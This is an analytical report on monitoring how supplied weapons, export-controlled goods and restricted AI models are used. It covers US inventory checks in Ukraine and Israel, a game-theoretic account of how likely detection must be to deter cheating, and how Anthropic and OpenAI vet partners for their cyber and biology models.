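War makes inspections harder just when the supplier is sending the most weapons. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the US embassy in Kyiv closed, and American staff could not carry out the required inventories of sensitive weapons in Ukraine. In July they began counting some of these weapons at transit points in other countries, and in October they resumed limited inventories inside Ukraine.

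In December 2022 the Defense Department changed its rules so that a partner in a war zone could count the weapons itself and report the results. Ukrainian forces could use bar code scanners to do this.

At first, inventories fell far behind. The Pentagon's internal auditor, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024), found that on 2 June 2023 they were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive items. Most were night-vision devices, but there were also drones and missiles, according to the Federal Times (2024). An overdue item had not been counted on time, but it may still have been where it should have been. The auditors reported no diversion, but said that looking for it was beyond the scope of the project.

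The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the overdue share fell from 60% of items in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, even though the total value of the sensitive items rose from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion over the same period. The evaluators credited Ukrainian self-reporting and better American procedures. The US military services also recorded more serial numbers before shipping the weapons.

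Self-reporting is weak because an officer who had sold a missile could report that it was still in the store. Serial numbers help, because American staff can compare the Ukrainian lists with their own database, and the two sides did find discrepancies this way. A serial number would also expose a false report of safe storage, but only if somebody found the missile elsewhere. An AI company whose customer has zero data retention depends on self-reporting in much the same way.

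GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) recommended that the Defense Department formally evaluate whether its modified checks worked, and the department agreed. In March 2026, officials said they would take steps to carry out the evaluation, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open. The fall in overdue inventories shows that Ukraine filed its reports, but nobody has formally assessed how well self-reporting guards against loss or misuse.

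Checking weapons by counting them also requires an accurate record of which ones arrived. GAO found that US officials sometimes recorded weapons as delivered while they were still in transit, weeks before they reached Ukraine. The Defense Department clarified its definition of delivery in June 2024.

American weapons that Ukraine received from other countries were also a problem. An ally that has bought American missiles can give them to Ukraine if the US government approves, but the American staff who kept the lists did not always learn of the approval. In its follow-up, the DoD Office of Inspector General found no inventory data in the US database for 30% of the items that Ukraine had received in this way. The Defense Department agreed to help the State Department write a policy for passing on the information.

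The same difficulties arose in Israel, although American staff there started with an established inspection program. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) assessed how well the Pentagon monitored its most sensitive equipment there. According to Noury (2025), the Pentagon kept records for only 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring in November 2024, down from 69% before the war in Gaza.

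According to the Dayton Daily News, 44% of the items available for inspection had up-to-date checks, and checks on the other 56% were more than 30 days overdue. This is more precise than "maintained records", which suggests that the Pentagon had no trace of the other 56%. The staff had also failed to keep accurate records of items that Israel had deployed or used up, which they could not inspect. The Jerusalem Post adds that, according to the auditors, incomplete monitoring does not imply that Israel misused the weapons.

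Staff shortages and travel restrictions explain much of the decline, but not why almost a third of the items lacked up-to-date checks before the war. The two Pentagon bodies responsible for the inspection office in Israel also hadn't carried out the inspections or assessments that might have revealed its difficulties. Both agreed to examine its work, remotely if necessary. The staff in Israel corrected the records of deployed items, and the auditors closed their recommendation to do so.

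### Misuse that inspections miss

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program checks the custody and storage of equipment, not its use, so even a perfect inventory would not have revealed Guatemala's misuse of its American Jeeps. Yet GAO found that the program's guidance lists preventing misuse as one of the program's purposes. When a member of Congress asked how the department would notice misuse less obvious than Guatemala's, the department pointed to Golden Sentry.

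On 31 August 2018, Guatemala's president, Jimmy Morales, announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed commission against corruption and organised crime, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. That day, seven Jeeps with mounted weapons circled the US embassy and later parked in front of the commission's headquarters. A Guatemalan official told the US government that the Jeeps were there to "protect different justice and security entities".

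More allegations followed. In October 2018 the press published a photograph that allegedly showed one of the Jeeps patrolling a university campus whose students had protested against Morales. In January 2019 two reports described Jeeps patrolling parts of Guatemala City. In October 2021 local media reported that security forces had used them against people protesting about a mining company. Defense Department officials tried to verify the photographs of that protest but could not establish where or when they were taken.

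The Jeeps were easy to spot in the capital because they drove past the embassy, but no American agency treated the allegations as its responsibility. Golden Sentry did not cover the Jeeps, so the State Department decided it did not have to investigate. The Defense Department said it only reports allegations and leaves investigations to State. As a result, neither department opened an official investigation into any of the five allegations. At first, their tracking lists included only one of them.

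In February 2019, after a policy review found repeated misuse, the Defense Department stopped giving new equipment and training to the border task forces that had received the Jeeps. In 2021 it proposed giving the Guatemalan army the 38 Jeeps it had held back. A member of Congress objected, and in September 2022 the vehicles were still in storage. In May 2022 the department also asked Guatemala to move the Jeeps it already had from the task forces to the army. Guatemala agreed, but had not done so by mid-July.

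Golden Sentry did not cover the Jeeps, but department officials told GAO they would not have responded differently if it had. They had raised the incidents with the Guatemalan government and applied similar standards anyway.

Officials expect to hear about misuse mainly from the press and other third parties, but they did not follow up on every report. In 2018 the Miami Herald reported that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American-made rifles. Neither department investigated. State Department officials told GAO they didn't know whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a government program, which an investigation might have established.

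In its reply to GAO, the Defense Department argued that its partners want to keep receiving American weapons, so they have a strong reason to follow the rules. It said that apparent violations are much more likely to be honest misunderstandings about when partners need American approval than deliberate evasion. That is probably true of most paperwork errors, but it is hard to believe when armed Jeeps were outside the headquarters of a commission that was reportedly investigating the president. The department agreed to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about use, and in September 2024 officials said they were working with the State Department on a study.

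### What happened after a bad result

When a BIS inspector cannot verify a buyer, specialists are supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list within days, so officials examine its next licence application more closely. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General checked how long this took for the 94 unverified results in its Russia and Belarus audit.

| Time from closing the check to watch-listing | Number of checks |
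| --- | --- |
| On time | 26 |
| 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| More than a year | 23 |
| Never | 15 |

The slowest entry took 706 days, and specialists added 19 of the parties only after the auditors asked about them. BIS attributed the delays to its workload when sanctions on Russia were growing fastest. BIS can also place a company on its public Unverified List, but it did so after only eight of the 94 checks. One company had not answered the inspector and had no premises at its supposed location in Hong Kong. The inspector recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

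BIS also failed to follow up on some bad results from China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that 76 of the 99 open checks had missed the deadlines for closing a case, half of them by more than a year. Inspectors had made most of the visits, but specialists had not submitted the results for a final rating. In 13 cases BIS therefore did not put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list, and in five it did not open a preliminary investigation. It corrected the 13 cases after the audit.

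An investigation can take years to produce a penalty, as a case generally lasts four to five. The inspector general had planned to examine how BIS prosecutes violations involving Russia and Belarus, but only seven of the 290 cases BIS opened during the period had closed, too few to assess.

With weapons, the State Department is responsible for the follow-up. GAO looked at how officials had learned of the 158 possible violations on the Defense Department's list, most of them from 2019 onwards. State officials said the main source was monitoring by US military staff at embassies. Officials learned of another 15 from the foreign partners themselves, 12 from news or social media, and two from intelligence. Department inspectors found four more when they visited countries to assess compliance.

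The partners' own reports were about lost equipment, storage problems and modifications. Those reports are useful, but a government that has used American vehicles to frighten its opponents is unlikely to report having done so.

Some incidents never reach the list, or reach it late. In four countries, American staff said they might help the partner fix a problem, such as the wrong lock on a storeroom, before reporting a violation. That seems sensible for a lock, but a Defense Department official also said that staff might not report poorly secured night-vision devices for fear of upsetting relations with the partner. The State Department had never defined which incidents it wanted reported. It learned of 17 of the listed incidents more than a month after the Defense Department did, and of at least one incident more than a year after American officials first identified it.

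Once an incident was on the list, the State Department had no set procedure or deadline for investigating it. The list gave a clear finding for only 32 of the 105 closed cases. Staff at one embassy had heard nothing about their cases and assumed there had been no violation.

Some of the unexamined cases were serious. In April 2022 the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The list gave the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official, interviewed in 2025, did not remember a 2020 allegation that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. That case was still open. In a third country, the government was suspected of tampering with an American weapon in November 2023. Over a year later, the investigation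 was unfinished and the US government was considering supplying more weapons of a similar type.

The State Department has sent Congress three reports since 2019, compared with more than 150 incidents, many of which were probably too minor to report. The law requires a report when a substantial violation of any kind may have occurred, and whenever a partner has transferred equipment without permission. A missing lock would not normally qualify. But the department could not show how it had decided whether to report the more serious incidents. Officials said they kept no official records of these decisions and had to search old emails to answer GAO's questions. They could not confirm whether they had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers.

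They also tended not to consider a report until they had confirmed a violation, although the law calls for a prompt report when a substantial violation may have happened. In one case, the department took 30 weeks to decide and report. The delay matters because Congress can itself declare a country ineligible for further American arms.

The department can impose a penalty once it confirms a violation. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars planned for it. In 2023 it introduced a staged procedure for reports that American weapons may have harmed civilians, so it already had a model for investigating other incidents.

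It accepted all six of GAO's recommendations in 2025, including written procedures for investigations and for deciding what to tell Congress. The Defense Department had rejected an earlier recommendation to clarify which allegations belong on its list, but in July 2025 it changed its handbook to require staff to record every potential violation reported to them.

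## How likely must detection be before cheating stops paying?

Even patchy checks can deter a buyer who has a lot to lose. How patchy they can be depends on what the buyer would gain from a violation and what it would lose if caught.

### The basic condition

Suppose a partner is considering a violation. If nobody notices, it gains G. If the supplier catches it, the partner makes nothing from the violation and loses L. Let p be the chance that somebody checks, and q the chance that a check notices the violation. The supplier then catches the partner with probability pq, so the partner's expected profit from cheating is

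(1 − pq) × G − pq × L

Cheating stops paying when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

pq ≥ G / (G + L)

If a partner would gain $10,000 from an undetected violation and lose $90,000 if caught, cheating stops paying when the chance of detection reaches 10%. The supplier could reach that threshold by checking every partner with a method that detects one violation in ten, or by checking one partner in ten with a method that detects every violation. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the same threshold for a general model in which inspections sometimes fail.

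The formula assumes that a partner who gets caught loses the gain. A smuggler does when customs officers seize the goods, but a partner who has already saved a working exploit keeps it. The condition then becomes pq ≥ G/L, or about 11% in the example. This barely changes the threshold when L is much larger than G. But if L is smaller than G, checking cannot deter the partner, who gains more than they lose even if detection is certain.

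### What one check in 14,560 can deter

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong, which put p at about 1 in 14,560. If we assume for now that BIS chose the shipments at random and that every check would have detected a diversion, so that q is 1, L would have to be about 14,560 times G. A buyer who could make $10,000 by diverting a machine would be deterred only if they expected to lose about $146 million if caught.

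In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for exporting equipment worth about $126 million to a Chinese company without a licence. The fine was twice the transaction value, the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). If an exporter's profit is a fifth of the sale price, the maximum fine is ten times the gain, so it deters only if the chance of detection is at least about one in ten.

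Most fines are lower, often much lower, as LexBlog notes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 53 completed administrative cases for fiscal 2025, with civil penalties of $108 million. Cadence Design Systems accounted for $95 million of that, so the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. Prison adds to L for individuals, but a foreign buyer may be beyond the reach of American courts and lose only its future supply.

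A smuggler who diverts many shipments runs a greater risk. Over 100 diverted shipments, the chance that BIS checks at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^100, or about 0.7%. To raise that chance to 50%, BIS would have had to check about 0.7% of all shipments, or some 65,000 over the five years. Even at that rate, the smuggler also earns more with each shipment, so repetition does little to make diversion less profitable.

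BIS doesn't choose which shipments to check at random. Suppose its specialists can identify a small group of shipments that includes all the diverted ones, and spread the same 642 checks at random within that group.

| Shipments BIS chooses from | Chance of a check per shipment | L needed to deter | Chance of at least one check in 100 diversions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 9.35 million | 1 in 14,560 | 14,560 × G | 0.7% |
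| The riskiest 1% | 1 in 146 | 145 × G | 50% |
| The riskiest 0.1% | 1 in 15 | 14 × G | 99.9% |

Narrowing the search to the right 1% helps as much as hiring a hundred times as many inspectors. Nobody knows how close BIS comes to that level of targeting. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded in its audit of the Russia and Belarus checks that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance.

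Targeting also fails if smugglers learn the criteria. If BIS watches new trading companies in Hong Kong, a smuggler can buy an old one in Malaysia, and p falls to zero. BIS should therefore choose some of its checks at random, even though those checks would find fewer violations.

### When each side reacts to the other

The calculation so far assumes that the chance of a check, like the chance of rain, doesn't depend on what the partner does. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. Police, for example, patrol more when drivers speed, and drivers speed more when police stay away.

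Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Tsebelis showed that in the simplest version of the game, a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections but does not reduce violations in the long run.

Suppose an AI company can audit a partner for $1,000, and an audit always catches a violation in time to prevent the $100,000 loss it would otherwise cause the company. Auditing is then worth the money only if more than 1% of partners cheat. Below that rate, the company stops auditing and cheating rises once partners notice, while above it the company audits more and cheating falls, so the rate settles at 1%. Doubling L, the partner's loss if caught, would deter partners for a while, but the company would respond by auditing less until cheating returned to 1%. Cutting the cost of an audit to $100 would lower the rate to 0.1%.

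This result depends on what the inspector gains from a penalty. In the model used by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes inspections more worthwhile and violations fall. The result also requires the inspector to cut back when cheating declines. An agency with a fixed budget and an annual target may not do that. If it doesn't, heavier penalties deter cheating as the basic formula predicts. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) revisits the problem with a model of how strategies spread through a population.

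Tsebelis's argument is most useful as a warning against relying on penalties alone. The Defense Department came close to doing so when it told GAO that its partners' wish for more American weapons gave them a strong reason to follow the rules. The strength of that reason depends on how likely partners think it is that someone would notice a violation.

### Committing to random checks

An inspector can do better by committing to a rate of checks in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who publicly decides at random, with known odds, whether to make each inspection. With the right odds, the other side complies for as long as the inspector has inspections left. The inspector has to keep to those odds even when everyone seems honest and an inspection looks like a waste of money.

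Inspections stop deterring a buyer once it knows none are left. Suppose a buyer knows it will get exactly one visit a year, it can cheat once a month, and the penalty for getting caught equals its gain from one month of cheating. In von Stengel's model, the inspector should give each month from January to November a 1 in 13 chance of the visit, and December a 2 in 13 chance. The buyer then behaves until the visit and cheats in every remaining month, which averages about five months a year.

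Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of inspections with an overall frequency. If every month has the same chance of an inspection, regardless of what happened before, an inspection in January doesn't make it safe to cheat in February. An AI company could do the same by auditing a fixed share of partners each month, chosen at random from all partners, including those audited the month before.

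Buyers rarely know the true odds of being caught and have to guess from what happens to others, so a supplier deters less cheating if it punishes violators in secret. Kolokoltsov and colleagues use a similar idea in their model, in which people copy whoever seems to be doing better. A trader who sees a rival get rich by diverting goods may well try it too.

### Warned or refused

Announcing how often checks happen helps, but giving the date of a check lowers q because the buyer has time to prepare. But arms and export inspectors often have to give notice. BIS specialists, for example, notify foreign governments or companies of pending checks.

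A criminal case over AI servers shows how a buyer warned of an inspection can deceive the inspectors. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, two insiders at an American server manufacturer and an outside broker used a Southeast Asian company to send servers with restricted AI chips to China. The manufacturer was Super Micro, and the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of its servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas for Super Micro's compliance team to inspect.

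They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man preparing the replicas, and prosecutors say the two used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

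In this case, the conspirators knew that checks were coming and tried to reduce q to zero. An inspector who only compared serial numbers could have approved a warehouse full of dummy servers. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have raised q a great deal. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat such deception as part of the game, since someone with an illegal action to hide can manipulate the data the inspector sees.

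A buyer can also refuse the check, and will do so whenever the penalty for refusing is smaller than the penalty for failing. L therefore can't exceed the penalty for refusing. If the supplier responds to a refusal only by adding a note to a file, a guilty buyer should always refuse. Switzerland dealt with this problem by cutting off arms supplies to Lebanon over the weapons Lebanon failed to show.

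### What a partner loses with its access

For a partner in a trusted-access program, L has three parts: the value of continued access over the best substitute, any legal penalties, and damage to the partner's reputation. The substitute matters because a partner that loses one model can usually switch to another.

Suppose the hospital-software company saves $3 million a year by using the restricted model and would save $2.4 million with the best alternative, so losing access would cost it $600,000 a year. If the restricted model will stay ahead for one more year, and lawsuits and lost customers would cost another $400,000, L is $1 million. Someone offers the company $50,000 to search a competitor's product for flaws. The threshold is 50,000/1,050,000, or just under 5%.

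A supplier that hosts the model can screen every request, so p is 1 and its detector needs to notice only about one such violation in 20. False alarms may make even this expensive. But if the flaw is in an open-source part that both companies use, q could be below 5%.

L also shrinks as substitutes improve. If an equally good model becomes available to everyone, the company risks only the $400,000 in legal and reputational losses, and the threshold rises to 11%. Deterrence is therefore weakest when a model's lead is nearly gone, although by then there is less of an advantage to protect.

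A front company has much less to lose. It has no reputation and no real products to repair, and its owners can register another company next month. Suppose they spend $20,000 to set one up and get it through vetting, and expect to earn $1 million by reselling access. The supplier would have to catch the company 98% of the time to make the scheme unprofitable. Keeping such a company out is far easier.

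When an insider acts alone, the penalty falls on the employer. For example, an employee might take $200,000 to run an outsider's requests through the employer's account. Revocation might cost the employer $1 million but costs the employee nothing directly. If the employee expects only to lose the job, and $100,000 in pay before finding another, the detection threshold is 67%.

The employer's loss still gives it a reason to watch its staff. Super Micro is not a defendant in the server case (Super Micro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026), but its shares plunged when prosecutors charged its co-founder (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026). The compliance employees and senior executives responsible for Applied Materials' illegal shipments no longer work there.

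Criminal law can raise the insider's own L much further. The most serious charge in the server case carries up to 20 years in prison. But that charge is based on export law, and an employee who breaks only an AI company's terms of use may not have committed a comparable crime.

### People whom penalties don't deter

Some violators don't make this calculation, or reach a different answer. A foreign intelligence service may value a stolen capability more than any fine, and can shelter the people who obtain it. Someone who wants to cause harm for ideological reasons may be willing to go to prison. Detecting these violators still lets the supplier close the account before they do more damage, but the threat of detection probably won't stop them from trying.

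The condition also leaves out the harm to everyone else. It compares only the partner's gain and loss, so it gives the same threshold for a violation that embarrasses a competitor and one that shuts down a hospital, if the partner gains the same from both. Suppose a program has 200 partners, roughly the number Anthropic expected in June, and each independently has a 1% chance of committing a serious violation in a given year. The chance of at least one that year is 87%. If a single use could do irreversible harm, the supplier has to block it in advance or withhold the capability, because detecting it afterward won't help the victims.

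Penalties also work poorly against negligence. An engineer who accidentally publishes an API key has not weighed G against L. The engineer's employer may have done so when it decided how much to spend on security. A larger L would justify spending more, but it would also give the employer a reason to hide the mistake when the supplier needs to hear about it quickly. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys is more useful, because a leaked key soon stops working even if nobody notices the leak.

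## How do AI companies decide who gets a restricted model?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide mostly by reviewing documents. They check an applicant's identity, line of work and account security, and ask for more proof before giving access to more dangerous capabilities. These checks matter more than any later penalty when the applicant is a front company with little to lose.

### Partners chosen by hand

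Anthropic itself picked the first partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much damage an attack on them would do. When it added about 150 organisations in June 2026, it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare companies, and every new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

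Choosing partners by importance rather than trustworthiness made little difference for the first 50, because companies that prominent had reputations to protect. Apple, for example, would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by misusing the model. Lesser-known companies are less likely to have such reputations, and many of them wanted to join. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and puts the June total at more than 200 companies and governments. In August Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to add operators of important infrastructure, but gave no new total.

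### An application with three tiers

Security teams that Anthropic hasn't picked can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026, the program had one tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful models. It now has three tiers and also covers Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the program as the way for security teams to get access to its newest restricted model, released in November.

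| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organisations | 25 | None |

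For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and states that it has certain protections, such as multi-factor login.

Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. A firm that tests customers' defences by breaking in with their permission can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

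The one-year rule is a good obstacle to front companies because owners who lose access can't immediately regain it by registering a new firm, though they could buy an old one. Defense Access has no such rule, and two days is a short time to check whether a company is real.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. The applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

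Partners can apply to use the model to serve customers as well as to secure their own organisation. One option is a managed service, in which the partner's staff operate the model and customers receive only the finished work. All tiers forbid certain uses, including denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference.

Anthropic's software enforces some of the conditions. If a company with Red Team Access on Anthropic's developer console has more than the 75 users it is allowed, all its workspaces lose the extra abilities until it is back within the limit. For other conditions, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word. Anthropic's rules for the program don't include the number of organisations it has admitted.

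### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started with identity checks. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) argues that a company often can't judge a request by its wording, so it should look at who is asking. The pilot also had an invite-only program for security researchers who needed a more capable or permissive model. Everyone admitted still had to refrain from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission.

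The program grew quickly. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, eight of them large banks or asset managers. By mid-May, the program had admitted thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams, according to Quartz (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted thousands of defenders in "2,000 approved organizations and workspaces". A workspace is a shared account, and one company can have several, so the number of organisations may be well below 2,000.

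By then OpenAI had made the program part of Daybreak, its line of security products, and split access into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, The Stack reported in August. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained specifically for security. It supports break-in tests and exploit validation and refuses fewer requests, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*. In testing, it reportedly found two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could have combined.

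A company that wants access fills in a form and may then have to pass a Know Your Business check, the corporate version of a know-your-customer (KYC) check. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an outside identity-verification firm, handles this check before OpenAI judges whether the company is eligible and suitable. Red requires separate eligibility. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, and since September they have also needed a physical security key to protect their accounts.

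OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That is a sensible way to allocate limited places, but an unknown researcher will find this benefit harder to prove than a bank will. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants must answer further questions both before and after they get access. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

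Approved security firms can use the models in work for their customers, but under the partner rules in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), they cannot give those customers access to the model.

### GPT-Rosalind

For biology, OpenAI built a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, which helps with work such as drug discovery and genetic analysis. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to business customers in the United States in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. An applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure environment.

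OpenAI offers its Rosalind models in two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model. Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers need another review to move up to Research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the company monitors Discovery more strictly, even though its users get less. Presumably the closer monitoring makes up for lighter vetting.

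Someone authorised to represent the organisation applies, passes an organisational check and describes the research and intended use. Approval covers internal work only. OpenAI describes the customers with the newest model as "a limited set" and gives no number. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI also offers to pay for access for teams building pandemic defences, and invites qualified applicants from any country.

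OpenAI requires its most detailed promises from customers in a program for biological work on its ordinary models. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer guarantees that its application is true and agrees to report any material change and to use the program only for the approved research. It must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It also agrees to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses its login details in breach of the terms, so it stands to lose much more from a violation than access to the model.

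Anthropic started later in biology. In August it said it had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos program for life scientists, which it was setting up with the US government. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Matching checks to the risk of the tool

The companies wrote their own access tiers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a common scale for models trained on biological data. The paper, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, bases the checks on how dangerous the tool is and whether the user gets a copy or only hosted access.

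| Risk level | Who may have a full copy | Who may have hosted access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A level 1 tool might predict whether two proteins will interact, while a level 4 tool might be trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data showing what different variants do. A tool belongs at a higher level if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature or works across many kinds of organism.

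A provider confirms that a user is legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution. To confirm the user's reason for wanting access, it might also call the user or check an ID, and look for publications. To confirm a specific project, it asks for documents such as a grant, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. A virologist who wants to download a level 4 model has to show that she has a specific project, while one who uses it over a network needs only a credible reason. Carter and Butchello justify the difference by noting that the host keeps control over a model used through a network.

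The framework is based on interviews and a workshop with people who build, fund or study such tools, so it reflects what practitioners think is workable. Nobody has shown that the tiers prevent misuse. Even level 4 is less strict than the checks that companies making DNA to order already apply to dangerous sequences, which often include a signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The paper responds that a software tool doesn't supply biological material.

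### Letting institutions vouch

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes leaving most of the vetting to the researcher's employer. Nobody can currently predict reliably from a protein's design whether it will be harmful, and a filter that compares designs with known pathogens will miss a new one. The paper therefore concludes that a provider should also ask whether it trusts the user, as banks do under rules against money laundering.

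In the first tier of their scheme, a scientist applies through her university or company. The institution confirms her identity and purpose, checks that she isn't on a government exclusion list, such as the US sanctions list, and vouches for her to the model's provider. The provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts. Independent researchers can ask an institution to sponsor them, and the sponsor is then responsible for overseeing their work.

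The second tier screens the model's designs, and the third looks for suspicious patterns over time. In both, the provider compares what the scientist does with what she said she would do. A design that resembles a flu protein would be unremarkable if she had said she was working on flu vaccines, but it would prompt a review if she had said she was studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A person, not software, decides whether to suspend her.

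An institution that repeatedly vouches for bad users could lose access for its whole staff. This puts the penalty on an organisation that can discipline the researcher, and the scheme could begin without a new law. Its weakness is that a university knows its scientists' qualifications much better than their intentions, and has a reason to vouch for them because it wants its laboratories to have the best tools. Feldman and colleagues concede that institutions can't see how their staff use a model, and leave that monitoring to the provider.

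### Starting with the defenders

Under differential access, an idea from 2025 for models with hacking abilities, developers first consider who needs the model. A developer that considers only how attackers could misuse a model may withhold it from defenders who could use it safely. Meanwhile, attackers can steal a similar model or wait for an open one.

In one approach, a developer promotes weak models to everyone, offers stronger ones to identified users with priority for certain defenders, and withholds the most dangerous from nearly everyone. It ranks defenders by how well they can secure and use the model, and by how much harm would follow if someone broke into their systems. A major software supplier scores high on both. A rural hospital may be vital to its area but have no security staff, so direct access would help it little and might add risk. The developer can help the hospital more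 by giving the model to the firm that supplies its security software.

Glasswing closely resembles one version of this idea, in which a small group of major defenders gets a powerful model early. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are closer to another, which authorises many independent security researchers and monitors them. In the most restrictive version, the model's operator attacks customers' systems itself, with their permission, and reports the weaknesses. Customers benefit from the model without using it, so there is hardly any end user to verify.

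### Compared with an arms licence

An AI partner usually makes its own promises about how it will use a restricted model, whereas an arms buyer with an end-user certificate has one from its own government. *Know Your Scientist* proposes that a sponsoring institution sign as well, but that institution would also benefit from the access. OpenAI's biology terms are stricter than a typical certificate in one respect, because they require the customer to report its own violations within a day.

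Specialized Access is the closest to an export licence because the supplier's government takes part in the review. In June the US government went further and temporarily decided which American organisations could have Mythos 5.

AI companies also lack anything like the State Department's watch list. The government lists that Feldman and colleagues recommend are an easy place to start, and every provider should use them. But they include only people and companies that a government has already identified, so a new front company won't appear on them.

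The State Department closely examines only a few hundred deals a year, whereas OpenAI approved up to 2,000 organisations in about seven months. AI companies seem to have chosen to check everyone lightly rather than a few in depth, which stops lazy impostors. With a few random visits or video calls a month, the companies would learn how many better-prepared impostors get through.

### Gaps in the vetting

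A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, which is fair to someone who applied from the wrong account, a mistake Anthropic warns about. But Anthropic's rules don't mention telling other companies about refusals, so an applicant it catches with a forged certificate could apply to OpenAI the same day. Feldman and colleagues want providers to share a list of users who have lost access for misuse, because otherwise those users move to another provider. It would make sense to add applicants who lied to that list, but not the many who are refused for innocent reasons.

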